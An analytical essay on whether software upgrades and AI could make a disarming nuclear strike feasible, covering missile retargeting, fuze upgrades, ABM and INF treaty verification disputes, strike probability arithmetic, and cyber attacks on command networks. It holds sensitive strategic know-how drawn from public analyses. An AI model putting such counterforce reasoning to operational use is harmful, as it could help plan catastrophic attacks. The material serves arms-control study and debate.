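To change the target of an early Minuteman missile, technicians had to load a new target tape at its silo. Minuteman II had a better onboard computer, which, according to the Air Force journal High Frontier, made remote retargeting possible and corrected more guidance errors. A system called the Command Data Buffer then let crews send new targets from their underground control centres, but this could take 30 or 40 minutes. Its successor, REACT, takes a few minutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. The Air Force had to install new electronics as well as software, but it put them underground, where satellites could not photograph them.

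Faster retargeting helps an attacker make up for missiles that fail. Suppose that one missile in five fails and that a warhead that arrives has an 86% chance of destroying its silo. The attacker then has a 69% chance of destroying each silo with one missile. If it can detect each failure and send a spare in time, the chance rises to about 83%, since both missiles would fail for only one silo in 25. In the Congressional Budget Office's model, replacing early failures in one Soviet attack raised expected American losses from about 60% to just under 70%. The office warned that replacing failures would be particularly demanding if the attacker also wanted two warheads to explode over each silo, because the replacement would have to arrive exactly when the failed missile was due.

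Faster retargeting also helps against mobile launchers. REACT's designers wanted crews to be able to retarget Minuteman III against the Soviet SS-24 and SS-25, which moved by rail and road, according to *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, an account on a website about the missile's history. Slow retargeting gives a launcher more time to drive away, just as slow image analysis does. With a flight time of about 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 5,900 square kilometres if retargeting takes 35 minutes, or about 1,500 if it takes three. Even the smaller area is far more than one warhead can cover.

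Retargeting speed matters more for a submarine close to its target, because its missiles arrive sooner. But a submerged submarine must first receive the order, and the low radio frequencies that penetrate seawater carry very little data.

None of these upgrades needed AI. Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of an earlier Trident fuze, the basis for the W76-1's fuze, as an "early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". The label is generous by today's standards, because the fuze compares a measured altitude with an expected one and adjusts the burst height. Guidance corrections and retargeting are also ordinary computing.

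### Whether rivals noticed

The United States disclosed much of this publicly. The Pentagon's 1978 statement to Congress described the Minuteman software. In 1997, Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, explained in a naval magazine that "just by changing the fuze" the Navy could make the W76 effective against hardened targets. The Navy planned five flight tests for 2001 to 2008 and received the first refurbished warhead 12 years after Nanos's article. The disclosures were easy to overlook because the warhead programme's official purpose was to replace ageing parts. Kristensen and colleagues think most American policymakers missed its significance.

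Whether Russian planners missed it is less clear. The article argues that they would almost surely see the fuze as making an American first strike more feasible, but it quotes no Russian official on the fuze. It ends with remarks by Vladimir Putin, which are about missile defence. Russia's new nuclear-powered underwater drone, which the article calls a hedge against American defences, was also a response to that visible programme. Missile defence therefore provoked an open Russian response even though Kristensen and colleagues consider it much the weaker of the two programmes, with a negligible ability to intercept warheads. Russia may also have responded to the fuze in ways that outsiders cannot see, for example by preparing to launch its silo missiles sooner.

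The Soviet Union published much less about its missiles than the United States did, so American analysts had to estimate their accuracy largely from other sources, such as flight tests they observed. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, they significantly overestimated the missiles' accuracy. The Soviets did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres until 1983, and first deployed them in 1988. American projections of how many Minuteman silos would survive an attack depended directly on these accuracy estimates, so the silos looked more vulnerable than they were. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that one proposed response, a force of mobile MX missiles, would cost $25.2 billion in 1978 dollars.

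## Air defences and launchers that an upgrade could turn to a strategic role

The Minuteman and Trident upgrades improved weapons that treaties already counted as strategic. Upgradeable systems are built for a permitted or limited role, but changes to their software or parts could fit them for a strategic one. They are harder for a treaty to deal with, and it may not count them at all. Since the 1960s the main cases have been air-defence missiles that might also stop ballistic warheads, including any that survived a first strike, and launchers that might also fire a forbidden missile.

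### The dispute over the Tallinn system

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began deploying a new surface-to-air missile, which American analysts called the Tallinn system after the Estonian city. By late 1967 they had identified more than 40 complexes, twice as many as a year earlier, according to the US intelligence estimate *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*. They expected 100 to 125 by the early 1970s. Almost every complex had three sites with six launchers each, so the finished network would have about 1,800 to 2,250. The Soviet Union was also building a system around Moscow that was plainly meant to stop ballistic missiles, but it had only 96 launchers. If the Tallinn system could stop warheads too, the finished network would give the Soviet Union about twenty times as many anti-missile launchers as it seemed to have.

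Most of the analysts judged that the missile, which they now called the SA-5, was meant for fast, high-flying aircraft and the missiles that bombers carry, rather than ballistic missiles. It appeared to have delta wings, which are useful only inside the atmosphere. They accepted that any good air-defence missile might have some chance of protecting its own site from a warhead. But they thought the Soviets would need tracking data from other radars, a new fire-control system and radar, and a new missile to make the SA-5 a strategic defence.

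Lieutenant General Joseph Carroll, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, dissented because he thought the evidence did not support so much confidence. In his view, the system could defend an area up to 20 nautical miles around each site if the Soviets added suitable nuclear warheads, computers and fire control. It could defend wider areas if it also received data from the big early-warning radars and a central command linked everything together. Even then, only about 30 of the existing complexes could do so, and only against missiles from the north and north-west, because the big radars covered no other directions. Carroll thought the system probably had no such capability, since so many conditions had to hold and years had passed without a sign of them, but he would not rule it out.

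The armed services disagreed even more widely. The Navy's intelligence chief thought the SA-5 had negligible capability against ballistic missiles. The Army's intelligence chief thought it already had some capability over much of the area it covered, provided that the early-warning radars helped. His Air Force counterpart thought the Soviets had probably designed it for missile defence and that it worked even without those radars.

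All four had the same evidence. Satellites could photograph the launchers, missiles and radars, but not the warheads, computers and communication links that made up most of Carroll's list. Only the large radars on the list were visible, and their small number was the strongest argument against a nationwide defence. Later evidence favoured the majority. A US government report in 1978 found that the SA-5 would still need "extensive and observable modifications", and the Soviet Union eventually sold the system to Libya. In the meantime, Soviet missile defences had played a significant part in the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, which greatly increased the number of warheads the Soviet Union faced.

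### Tests and radars as substitutes for capability

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two small sites with at most 100 launchers each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. These limits would have meant little if either side could have turned hundreds of air-defence sites into missile defences. Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the Americans had included a limit on upgrades to surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) in their draft treaty by July 1971. The Soviet negotiators may have worried that the treaty's definitions would restrict improvements to their air defences, but by that September the two sides had agreed on the principle of limiting SAM upgrades.

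Article VI of the treaty barred both sides from giving other systems the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles. This was the rule the Americans cared about, but compliance was nearly impossible to check, for the reasons that had divided their own intelligence chiefs. The article therefore also barred the parties from testing other systems "in an ABM mode". Each side could observe the other's tests because they take place in the open, at known ranges, against targets that its sensors can track.

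The test ban works only if a state would not rely on a capability it had never tried. This is a reasonable assumption for a defence against nuclear warheads, since a failure could lead to the loss of a city. Flight tests of Minuteman III give another reason to believe it, because they revealed software errors that engineers had not found on the ground. But a government in a desperate war might use its air defences against warheads anyway, and an attacker planning a first strike would have to allow for that.

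Radars were a second visible sign. An air-defence radar covers too little of the sky and detects missiles too late to handle a ballistic missile attack without directions from a much larger radar, which takes years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, where they would be poor at managing a battle overhead and easy to attack. An agreed statement restricted other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. It capped the product of a radar's average power in watts and its antenna area in square metres at three million. An antenna 20 metres square reaches the limit at 7,500 watts. A satellite can measure the antenna, and listening stations can estimate the power from the signals.

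### Arguments over what the signs meant

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed an SA-5 radar operating at the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan during missile-defence tests. The Soviets may have been using the radar to track the tests for safety or measurement, or they may have been adapting it to track warheads. The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum the treaty had created for such questions, and the activity soon stopped.

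The two governments then wrote a more exact definition, which they kept secret. From 1978, a radar counted as tested in an ABM mode if it guided an anti-missile interceptor. Tracking a strategic missile counted only if an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. In 1985 they tightened the rules again. Neither side could operate air-defence equipment at a test range during such tests except to keep aircraft safe or defend the range, and each had to report and explain any such case.

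The most serious dispute was over a large phased-array radar that the Americans found under construction in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, about 750 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. It pointed north-east across Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed anywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) found this explanation fairly credible. It argued that the site was so bad for early warning that the radar was more likely meant to direct attacks on satellites. It dismissed the idea that the Soviets had merely wanted to avoid building in the Arctic.

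In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the government agreed to pull it down. It now appears to have been an early-warning radar that filled a gap more cheaply than one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia would have done. Anyone with satellite photographs could measure where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the Soviet Union could not hide the breach. Soviet officials could still dispute the breach for six years, because the treaty's exemption for satellite tracking depended on the radar's purpose.

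The United States also faced a dispute over the phased-array radars it installed at its early-warning stations at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Washington said it was modernising stations that predated the treaty. Its former negotiators were divided. Sidney Graybeal defended both radars, but John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, rated Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70 on a scale where 100 was the clearest violation.

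Air-defence missiles remained a problem because the treaty permitted defences against short-range ballistic missiles but did not define the upper limit of short range. The Soviet Union tested its SA-12 against a missile with a range of about 900 kilometres. The Reagan administration suspected that the SA-12 could also stop strategic warheads, and the first Bush administration repeated the suspicion in 1990 but conceded that the evidence was insufficient. Meanwhile, the United States was upgrading its own air-defence missile, Patriot, to stop short-range ballistic missiles.

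### Drawing the line at five kilometres per second

The problem became urgent after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States began developing better regional defences, including one called THAAD. According to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), a 1993 Pentagon review concluded that testing THAAD would break the treaty as people then understood it. The Clinton administration therefore proposed to count any system as regional if it had never been tested against a target faster than 5 km/s.

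The speed of a ballistic missile is a good measure because it largely determines how far the missile flies. If the Earth's curvature is included and air resistance ignored, the least speed needed to cover a given range is

v = 7.9 km/s × √(2s ÷ (1 + s)), where s = sin(range ÷ 12,740 km)

The angle is in radians, and 12,740 kilometres is the Earth's diameter.

| Range | Least speed | Example |
|---|---|---|
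| 900 km | 2.9 km/s | Target in the SA-12 tests |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s | Shortest-range Soviet submarine missile that the 1970s strategic arms agreements covered |
| 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s | Upper limit in the 1997 rule |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | Intercontinental missile |

Real missiles need slightly less speed than this, because their engines stop high above the ground and partway to the target. A limit of 5 km/s therefore corresponds to a range of about 3,500 kilometres.

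The faster a warhead travels, the less time the defender has to react. If a radar detects a warhead 700 kilometres away, the defender has 140 seconds if it is travelling at 5 km/s and 100 seconds at 7 km/s. An interceptor flying at 3 km/s could travel at most 420 kilometres in the first case and 300 in the second, so the warhead's higher speed roughly halves the area the interceptor can reach.

Russia wanted limits on capability as well as testing. Podvig reports that it proposed a maximum interceptor speed of 3 km/s and wanted to discuss radar power and the number and location of interceptors. The Americans rejected most of this. In January 1995 they unilaterally declared that THAAD complied with the treaty, and they tested it that April. Russia could hardly file a formal complaint while it was still negotiating the rule, so it accused the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

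The two governments signed a compromise in September 1997. The *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) allowed systems with interceptors no faster than 3 km/s if their test targets stayed below a speed of 5 km/s and a range of 3,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, systems with faster interceptors had to respect the same target limits, but each country would judge for itself whether such a system complied. The presidents' joint statement of March 1997, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), also called for a ban on space-based regional interceptors and a yearly exchange of detailed plans.

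This was the most precise rule anyone had written for an upgradeable system, and an outsider could check it by tracking a test target. But Podvig notes that the rule for slower interceptors did not restrict sensors, the number of systems or their location. The lack of limits on sensors was a weakness because a regional system that receives tracking data from a radar far ahead of it can launch its interceptors earlier and recover much of the time it loses against a faster warhead. This might take only a data link and new software. Podvig also notes that the agreements left faster interceptors and space-based sensors unresolved. The agreements never came into force, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

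### Visible marks of an aircraft's role

Bombers presented a similar problem in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, because a tanker or submarine-hunting aircraft may share its airframe with a heavy bomber. The SALT II text (1979) counted every aircraft of a bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which were features that a satellite could see and that showed the aircraft could not perform a bomber's mission. A lack of bomb-bay doors would qualify, but a different coat of paint would not.

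The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers of the same type as one of its bombers. It promised that within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the tankers would have visible differences that affected what they could do. The treaty exempted the Tu-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tu-95 bomber, by name, but only in its existing configuration. The rule was weaker for heavy bombers that already counted under the treaty. Those with long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those without, but the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force met this rule by adding a small curved fairing where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52s joined the body.

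The treaty assumed the worst about whole types of missile and launcher. If either side had tested a launcher with an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted as an intercontinental missile launcher. If either side had tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if it carried only one. The treaty also counted every silo at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as holding multiple-warhead missiles, because the Americans could not tell from outside which ones did.

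Under these rules, a state gained nothing by hiding an upgrade in some of its weapons, because the others already counted. The drawback was that it might have to count weapons that had no such capability. The method also works only if the rule can refer to something visible. Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles in the SALT II talks concerns a weapon whose range and warhead type outsiders cannot reliably determine by inspecting it, watching its test flights or noting what carries it. The negotiators agreed to treat a type of cruise missile as long-range once anyone had flown it more than 600 kilometres, but a state could keep its test flights under that distance by loading less fuel.

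### Aegis Ashore and the Tomahawk

A major recent dispute over an upgradeable system concerned two American missile-defence sites in Europe. Both use Aegis Ashore, a land version of the system that American warships use to intercept ballistic missiles. The site at Deveselu in Romania became operational in 2016, and NATO took over a second, at Redzikowo in Poland, in 2024. Each has 24 launch cells for the SM-3, an interceptor that destroys warheads above the atmosphere by hitting them.

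The trouble arose because the cells belong to the Mk 41 vertical launching system. On ships, the Mk 41 is a grid of upright tubes that hold many kinds of missile in sealed canisters, including the Tomahawk cruise missile, which has a range of about 1,600 kilometres. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed Tomahawks at sea but banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers.

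Russia argued that a Mk 41 launcher became forbidden once the Americans put it on land, whatever it held. The US State Department replied in December 2017 that the Aegis Ashore launcher was not the same as the one on ships, although the two shared some structural parts. It said the sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch Tomahawks. The department also pointed out that the treaty exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space.

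Both sides could appeal to the treaty's rule on types, which resembled the one in SALT II. If either side had tested a launcher with a banned ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of banned missiles. The Americans could say that nobody had ever fired a Tomahawk from an Aegis Ashore launcher. The Russians could say that the shipboard version had fired thousands, and that moving it ashore did not make it a different type. The American case was the stronger reading of the treaty, because firing from a ship did not count as testing a ground launcher, but the Russian case better described what the equipment might be able to do.

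The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, citing a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, that it said flew farther than the treaty allowed. Sixteen days later it fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on a trailer at San Nicolas Island, off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the launcher was not the same as those in Romania and Poland. President Vladimir Putin said the Americans could now fire such missiles from both sites just by changing the software.

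The test proved less than either statement implied. It showed that a Mk 41 could launch a Tomahawk from land, so the tubes were no obstacle, but the trailer came with its own control equipment, so the test did not show how much work the European sites would need. Putin's claim that only the software would need to change contradicts the American list of missing parts. No public evidence shows how long it would take to add those parts.

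Converting the sites would bring little military gain. Together they have 48 launch cells, about half as many as a single American destroyer. A Tomahawk is subsonic and would need roughly an hour and a half to reach Moscow from Redzikowo. Russia's concern makes more sense if its planners expected more sites to follow, or worried about a low-flying missile that their warning radars might miss.

### What inspectors could establish

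In October 2020 Putin proposed that Russia inspect the Aegis Ashore sites and the United States inspect Russian bases in Kaliningrad for the 9M729. In January 2022, as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine, the United States made a similar offer in a confidential document that the Spanish newspaper El País published. The United States was willing to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two Aegis Ashore sites, if Russia allowed similar checks at two missile bases of America's choosing. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the talks lapsed.

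The offer covered the missiles but not the software, and an inspection probably could not have achieved more. Inspectors could quickly open the 24 cells at each site and look at the canisters, and a few random visits a year would make it risky to keep Tomahawks there. They could also check that the sites lacked the hardware a Tomahawk needs, such as consoles and cables, if the Americans were willing to show them what that equipment looks like on a ship.

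Software is much harder to check. The usual method is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a program and that changes if any part of the program changes. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of the program at Deveselu with that of a version they had already examined. But they would first have to examine that version, and Russia could learn a good deal about how to defeat American interceptors from the code that guides them. Inspectors would also have to trust the machine that produced the fingerprint, since a rigged one could report the number they expected.

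Even an honest result would be valid only until the inspectors left. The Navy already has working Tomahawk software on its ships, and copying it to a computer ashore would take minutes or hours. An inspection could prove at most that the site could not fire Tomahawks that day with the equipment present. This would still be useful if the missing hardware took weeks to install and satellites could see the work, because Russia would then have some warning. It would be of little use if, as Putin claimed, only the software had to change.

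A visible difference of the SALT II kind would have avoided the question, but the two missiles are too similar in size. The SM-3 is about 6.6 metres long and a Tomahawk with its booster about 6.3, and both are just over half a metre across at their widest, so any cell too small for a Tomahawk would also be too small for the interceptor. The Americans could have designed a different launcher for the land sites, but they chose the existing one because the Navy had already paid for it and knew that it worked.

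Russia's 9M729 missile raised the same difficulty. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed foreign officers the 9M729's canister and launcher and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its container.

### A regional interceptor hits an intercontinental target

In November 2020 the destroyer USS John Finn, sailing near Hawaii, used an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor to destroy a target representing an intercontinental missile. The United States and Japan had developed the Block IIA to stop shorter-range missiles, and Congress had ordered the test to find out whether it could also stop intercontinental ones. The target was launched from Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands. The ship fired using tracking data that other sensors sent through the military's command network.

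The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent tests like this one. The test would have broken the treaty's ban on sea-based missile defences and exceeded the 1997 limit on target speed. It also showed how a system can gain a strategic role without any change that a satellite could photograph, because much of the difference came from the network that gave the ship its targeting data. The interceptor's speed, which software cannot increase, mattered too. An older, slower SM-3 with the same data would have had much less chance of hitting the target.

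One success against a single target, at a time the testers chose, is weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform against a real attack with many warheads and decoys, but Russian and Chinese planners still have to consider it. They can count American destroyers and the 90 or more cells on each, but they cannot see how many of those cells hold a Block IIA. Under the old type rule, they could at least have relied on the absence of a test.

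No such rule now applies. The last remnant was in New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty barred both sides from putting interceptors into launchers for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, and from converting interceptor launchers to hold those missiles. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia had already announced in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying missiles of the ranges banned by the INF Treaty.

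The United States now also has launchers that openly do what Russia accused Aegis Ashore of being able to do, which is fire Tomahawks from land. The US Army's Typhon system carries cells derived from the Mk 41 on trailers and fires both Tomahawks and the SM-6, a missile that can hit aircraft as well as surface targets. The Army took it to the Philippines in 2024. Typhon is easy to recognise in satellite images, but they don't show which of the two missiles is in each cell.

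## How far software alone could go towards a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to work against every part of a rival's arsenal on the same day, so a large improvement against one part may be worth little by itself. The table rates what the leading states could do with their existing satellites, submarines, missiles and interceptors if they added better software and small components hidden inside the weapons.

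| Link in the chain | Upgrades to existing assets | What the attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | Could suffice, if the silos do not launch first | Nothing that a satellite would see |
| Launchers and submarines at base | Hardly needed, because the positions are known | Surprise |
| Dispersed launchers | Would help but fall short | More satellites or drones, and a way to see into tunnels |
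| Submarines at sea | Would help but fall short, except perhaps against a very small fleet | Seabed sensors, underwater drones and more hunters |
| Command and warning networks | Might delay a response | Any assurance that the attack would work |
| Interception of survivors | Would help against a few warheads | Thousands of new interceptors |

Hidden upgrades help a disarming strike most against silos. Based on kill probabilities from Kristensen and colleagues, firing two submarine warheads with the old fuze at each of Russia's 136 silos would leave about 34 intact on average. With the new fuze, about three would survive.

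Software speeds up the search for dispersed launchers, but it cannot reveal a launcher under a roof. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks a state with no lead in AI could already build a satellite network able to follow trucks across a whole country. A defender could respond within weeks or months by covering remote patrol roads with opaque cloth and radar-blocking metal mesh. Pimpale also expects submarines to keep their advantage if the forces hunting them improve only their signal processing, and Stefanick agrees.

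Interception depends mostly on how many interceptors and warheads there are. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. Four interceptors fired at each of 11 warheads would have a 63% chance of stopping all 11. If software distinguished warheads from decoys better and raised the hit rate to 80%, the chance would be 98%, and a rival counting interceptors would see no change. But a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and 44 interceptors that can each hit one warhead could stop at most 44 of them.

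### Why 99 percent is not enough

If an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of n targets, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ. For 100 targets this gives:

| Chance against each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

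Against 100 silos, an upgrade that raises the chance of destroying each one from 50% to 90% cuts the expected number of survivors from 50 to 10, but still leaves almost no chance of destroying them all. Two warheads with the new fuze aimed at each of Russia's 136 silos would have a 98% chance of destroying any given silo, but only a 7% chance of destroying all of them. A third warhead at each would raise the chance of destroying all of them to 69% and use 408 of the 506 such warheads that the Navy had deployed. If one warhead in ten failed to arrive or explode, two per silo would leave about seven silos intact, and the chance of destroying all 136 would fall below 0.1%.

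Failures can be shared across many weapons or targets, especially where software is involved, because the same program runs in every missile of a type or examines every image. The rounding error in Minuteman III's guidance computers affected the whole force. Suppose an attacker normally has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, but there is a 5% chance of a shared fault that cuts this to 50% for every target. The attacker then has an 86% chance of destroying them all. If failures were independent and the average success rate were the same, 97.4%, the chance would be only 7%.

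Shared faults therefore make a perfect strike more likely, but they also leave a 5% chance that about 50 targets survive. The attacker's leaders could not check the 5% figure, because their tests would have missed any undiscovered fault. A defender can also try to create a shared fault, for example by changing every launcher's appearance just before a crisis so that the launchers no longer match the attacker's library of signatures.

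### Forces that stay at base

A disarming strike is easier when most of the targets are not hiding. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their intercontinental mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations their rivals know, and most of their missile submarines are in port. Pimpale therefore considers a strike without warning the most feasible kind. The attacker would have to find a few submarines at sea and hit the remaining forces before they could launch, and software for recognising launchers on the road would hardly matter.

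The submarines alone would still make the plan risky. If three were at sea and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, it would have a 73% chance of destroying all three.

An attacker would also have trouble hiding its preparations. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces the modern debate to Lieber and Press's "The End of MAD?" (MAD is mutual assured destruction). According to Pimpale, their 2006 plan for an American strike on an unprepared Russia had 799 aim points and needed 2,890 warheads. Better accuracy would reduce that number, but the United States had only about 1,750 warheads deployed in 2019, according to Kallenborn. Lieber and Press proposed getting more submarines to sea by keeping some out late while their replacements left on schedule, which Russia might take for a few late returns. They also thought the Air Force could ready its bombers unnoticed. Pimpale doubts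 this, because Russia has imaging satellites too. If Russia saw the signs and dispersed its forces, they would be harder to destroy.

The victim could also fire its silo missiles before the attacking warheads landed, a practice called launch on warning. Russian doctrine since 2024 and a Chinese military text allow for it, though Pimpale suspects that both governments would wait for at least one explosion. Submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could reach targets 2,000 kilometres away in about ten minutes, while Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond.

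### Cyber operations against command and warning networks

An attack on a rival's computers needs less visible hardware than any other route to a disarming strike. For the rival to launch on warning, its sensors must detect the incoming missiles, the report must reach its leaders, they must judge it and decide, their order must reach the crews, and its own missiles must leave their silos and fly clear. All this must happen within ten to thirty minutes, so a delay at any step could leave the rival's missiles in the ground when the warheads arrive.

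AI makes such an attack more plausible. Pimpale argues that much of the software in these networks is old and almost certainly has flaws, and AI is good at searching for flaws. Keeping a network off the internet does not fully protect it, as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, spread to isolated machines. Even so, in a shorter article Pimpale considers attackers unlikely to hack warning systems outright and expects them at most to confuse or delay the defender. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are not networked, so the systems that transmit launch orders are the likelier weak point.

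In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks and the hardest to assess, and gives three reasons for doubt.

One obstacle is redundancy. Nuclear states protect their command networks better than almost any others, and they run several in parallel on different frequencies and with different software, including some that are hardly digital. If an attacker had to disable four networks and had an independent 80% chance against each, it would disable all four only 41% of the time. The defender can also use AI to find and patch its own flaws. A patch may remove the attacker's capability overnight, and the attacker may not know.

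The attacker would also need to stay inside the network, perhaps for years, and the defender might discover the intrusion at any time. The defender could easily mistake an intruder in its launch system for the start of a nuclear attack.

Finally, the attacker cannot test its malware on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war. It would have to use a copy of the network built from whatever its spies had learned. This is probably the most serious of the three objections. Even though the Air Force could inspect its own missile software line by line, it needed flight tests to find errors, and an attacker would know far less about a rival's secret network.

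Even a completely successful software attack would only gain time, perhaps minutes or hours according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum. That helps against silos, which the attacker can hit within minutes, but much less against submarines in the open ocean, which might take weeks to find.

### Pimpale's route through cheaper hardware

Pimpale's scheme for disarming a nuclear power relies on satellite networks, space-based interceptors and more accurate weapons rather than on software alone. Pimpale expects AI to make this hardware cheaper by doing much of the design, testing and paperwork, cutting the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to about $3 million. A fleet of 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Today a star tracker, the small camera a satellite uses to work out which way it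 is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale's own figures raise doubts about savings on this scale. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the original costs would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale accepts that this is the main uncertainty, since much of the knowledge needed to run a production line is unwritten.

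The size of the fleet is also disputed. The forum essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, since only a few are near the launch site at any moment. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one place, and far fewer of the faster-burning missiles that a great power would use. Pimpale concedes that a submarine firing ten or more missiles in quick succession could exhaust the interceptors within reach. Winter-Levy, by contrast, cites a cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

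Of the parts of Pimpale's plan, software could contribute most to more accurate guidance, because much of the work lies in signal processing and the code inside the warhead. An attacker could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead at a CEP of 50 metres, or with a 0.3-kiloton warhead at 10 to 15 metres. Pimpale estimates that such weapons could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order a strike. Flight tests of the new guidance would probably still be visible.

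Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needs, including two to four for a system to find submarines and three to five for missile defences. The defender would adapt most slowly at sea. It could cover its roads in months, but new submarines would take at least five to seven years, even with AI doing most of the design. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, and Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks on its own in the early 2030s. The leading models of late 2026 already often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI is therefore ahead of that part of the forecast, but faster programming does not mean that factories will speed up as much.

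The attacker could build all this openly or in secret, and secrecy would give the defender less reason to prepare. Pimpale suggests, for example, that a state might covertly adapt communications satellites such as Starlink to pick up radar echoes. Outsiders could count the satellites without learning their new purpose. The idea is speculative, and existing Starlink satellites cannot send out strong enough radar pulses themselves. A secret plan would also fail if a spy exposed it, and the attacker would gain nothing from it without actually fighting a nuclear war.

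A state that built openly could hope its rival would give in without a fight, and would have less to fear from spies. But its rival would have years to work on countermeasures. Pimpale argues that the state with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next.

The need for missile defence makes a secretly prepared disarming strike much less plausible. Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the scheme but says that nobody could disguise a large interceptor fleet. A secret attacker would therefore have to do without interceptors or reveal them, and would lose much of the advantage of secrecy either way.

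### Deception and problems too hard to compute

RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that more data and better algorithms will ever reliably reveal hidden forces. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, sets out two arguments.

Data can be wrong because sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so an analyst needs a theory of which reports to discount. Collecting more reports cannot settle whether that theory is right, because those reports may be false too.

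The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Suppose that several satellite images each show the same twenty vehicles, and the attacker wants to match each vehicle across the images. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the vehicles in one image with those in the next, but a computer can quickly find the best match between two images without trying them all. With three or more images, if the match must also account for how each vehicle changed speed and direction, the general problem is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of vehicles grows. A computer could handle twenty vehicles, but it might not be able to handle thousands of similar trucks and decoys.

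Lin points out that this second argument concerns the worst case, so real searches may be easier, and that a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. Both points are sound, but they help an ordinary commander more than one planning a disarming strike. A nearly correct picture of the battlefield can be enough to win a battle, but any launchers missing from a nearly complete list could fire back. The defender can also use decoys to push the problem towards the worst case. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but is unsure about calling the search intractable.

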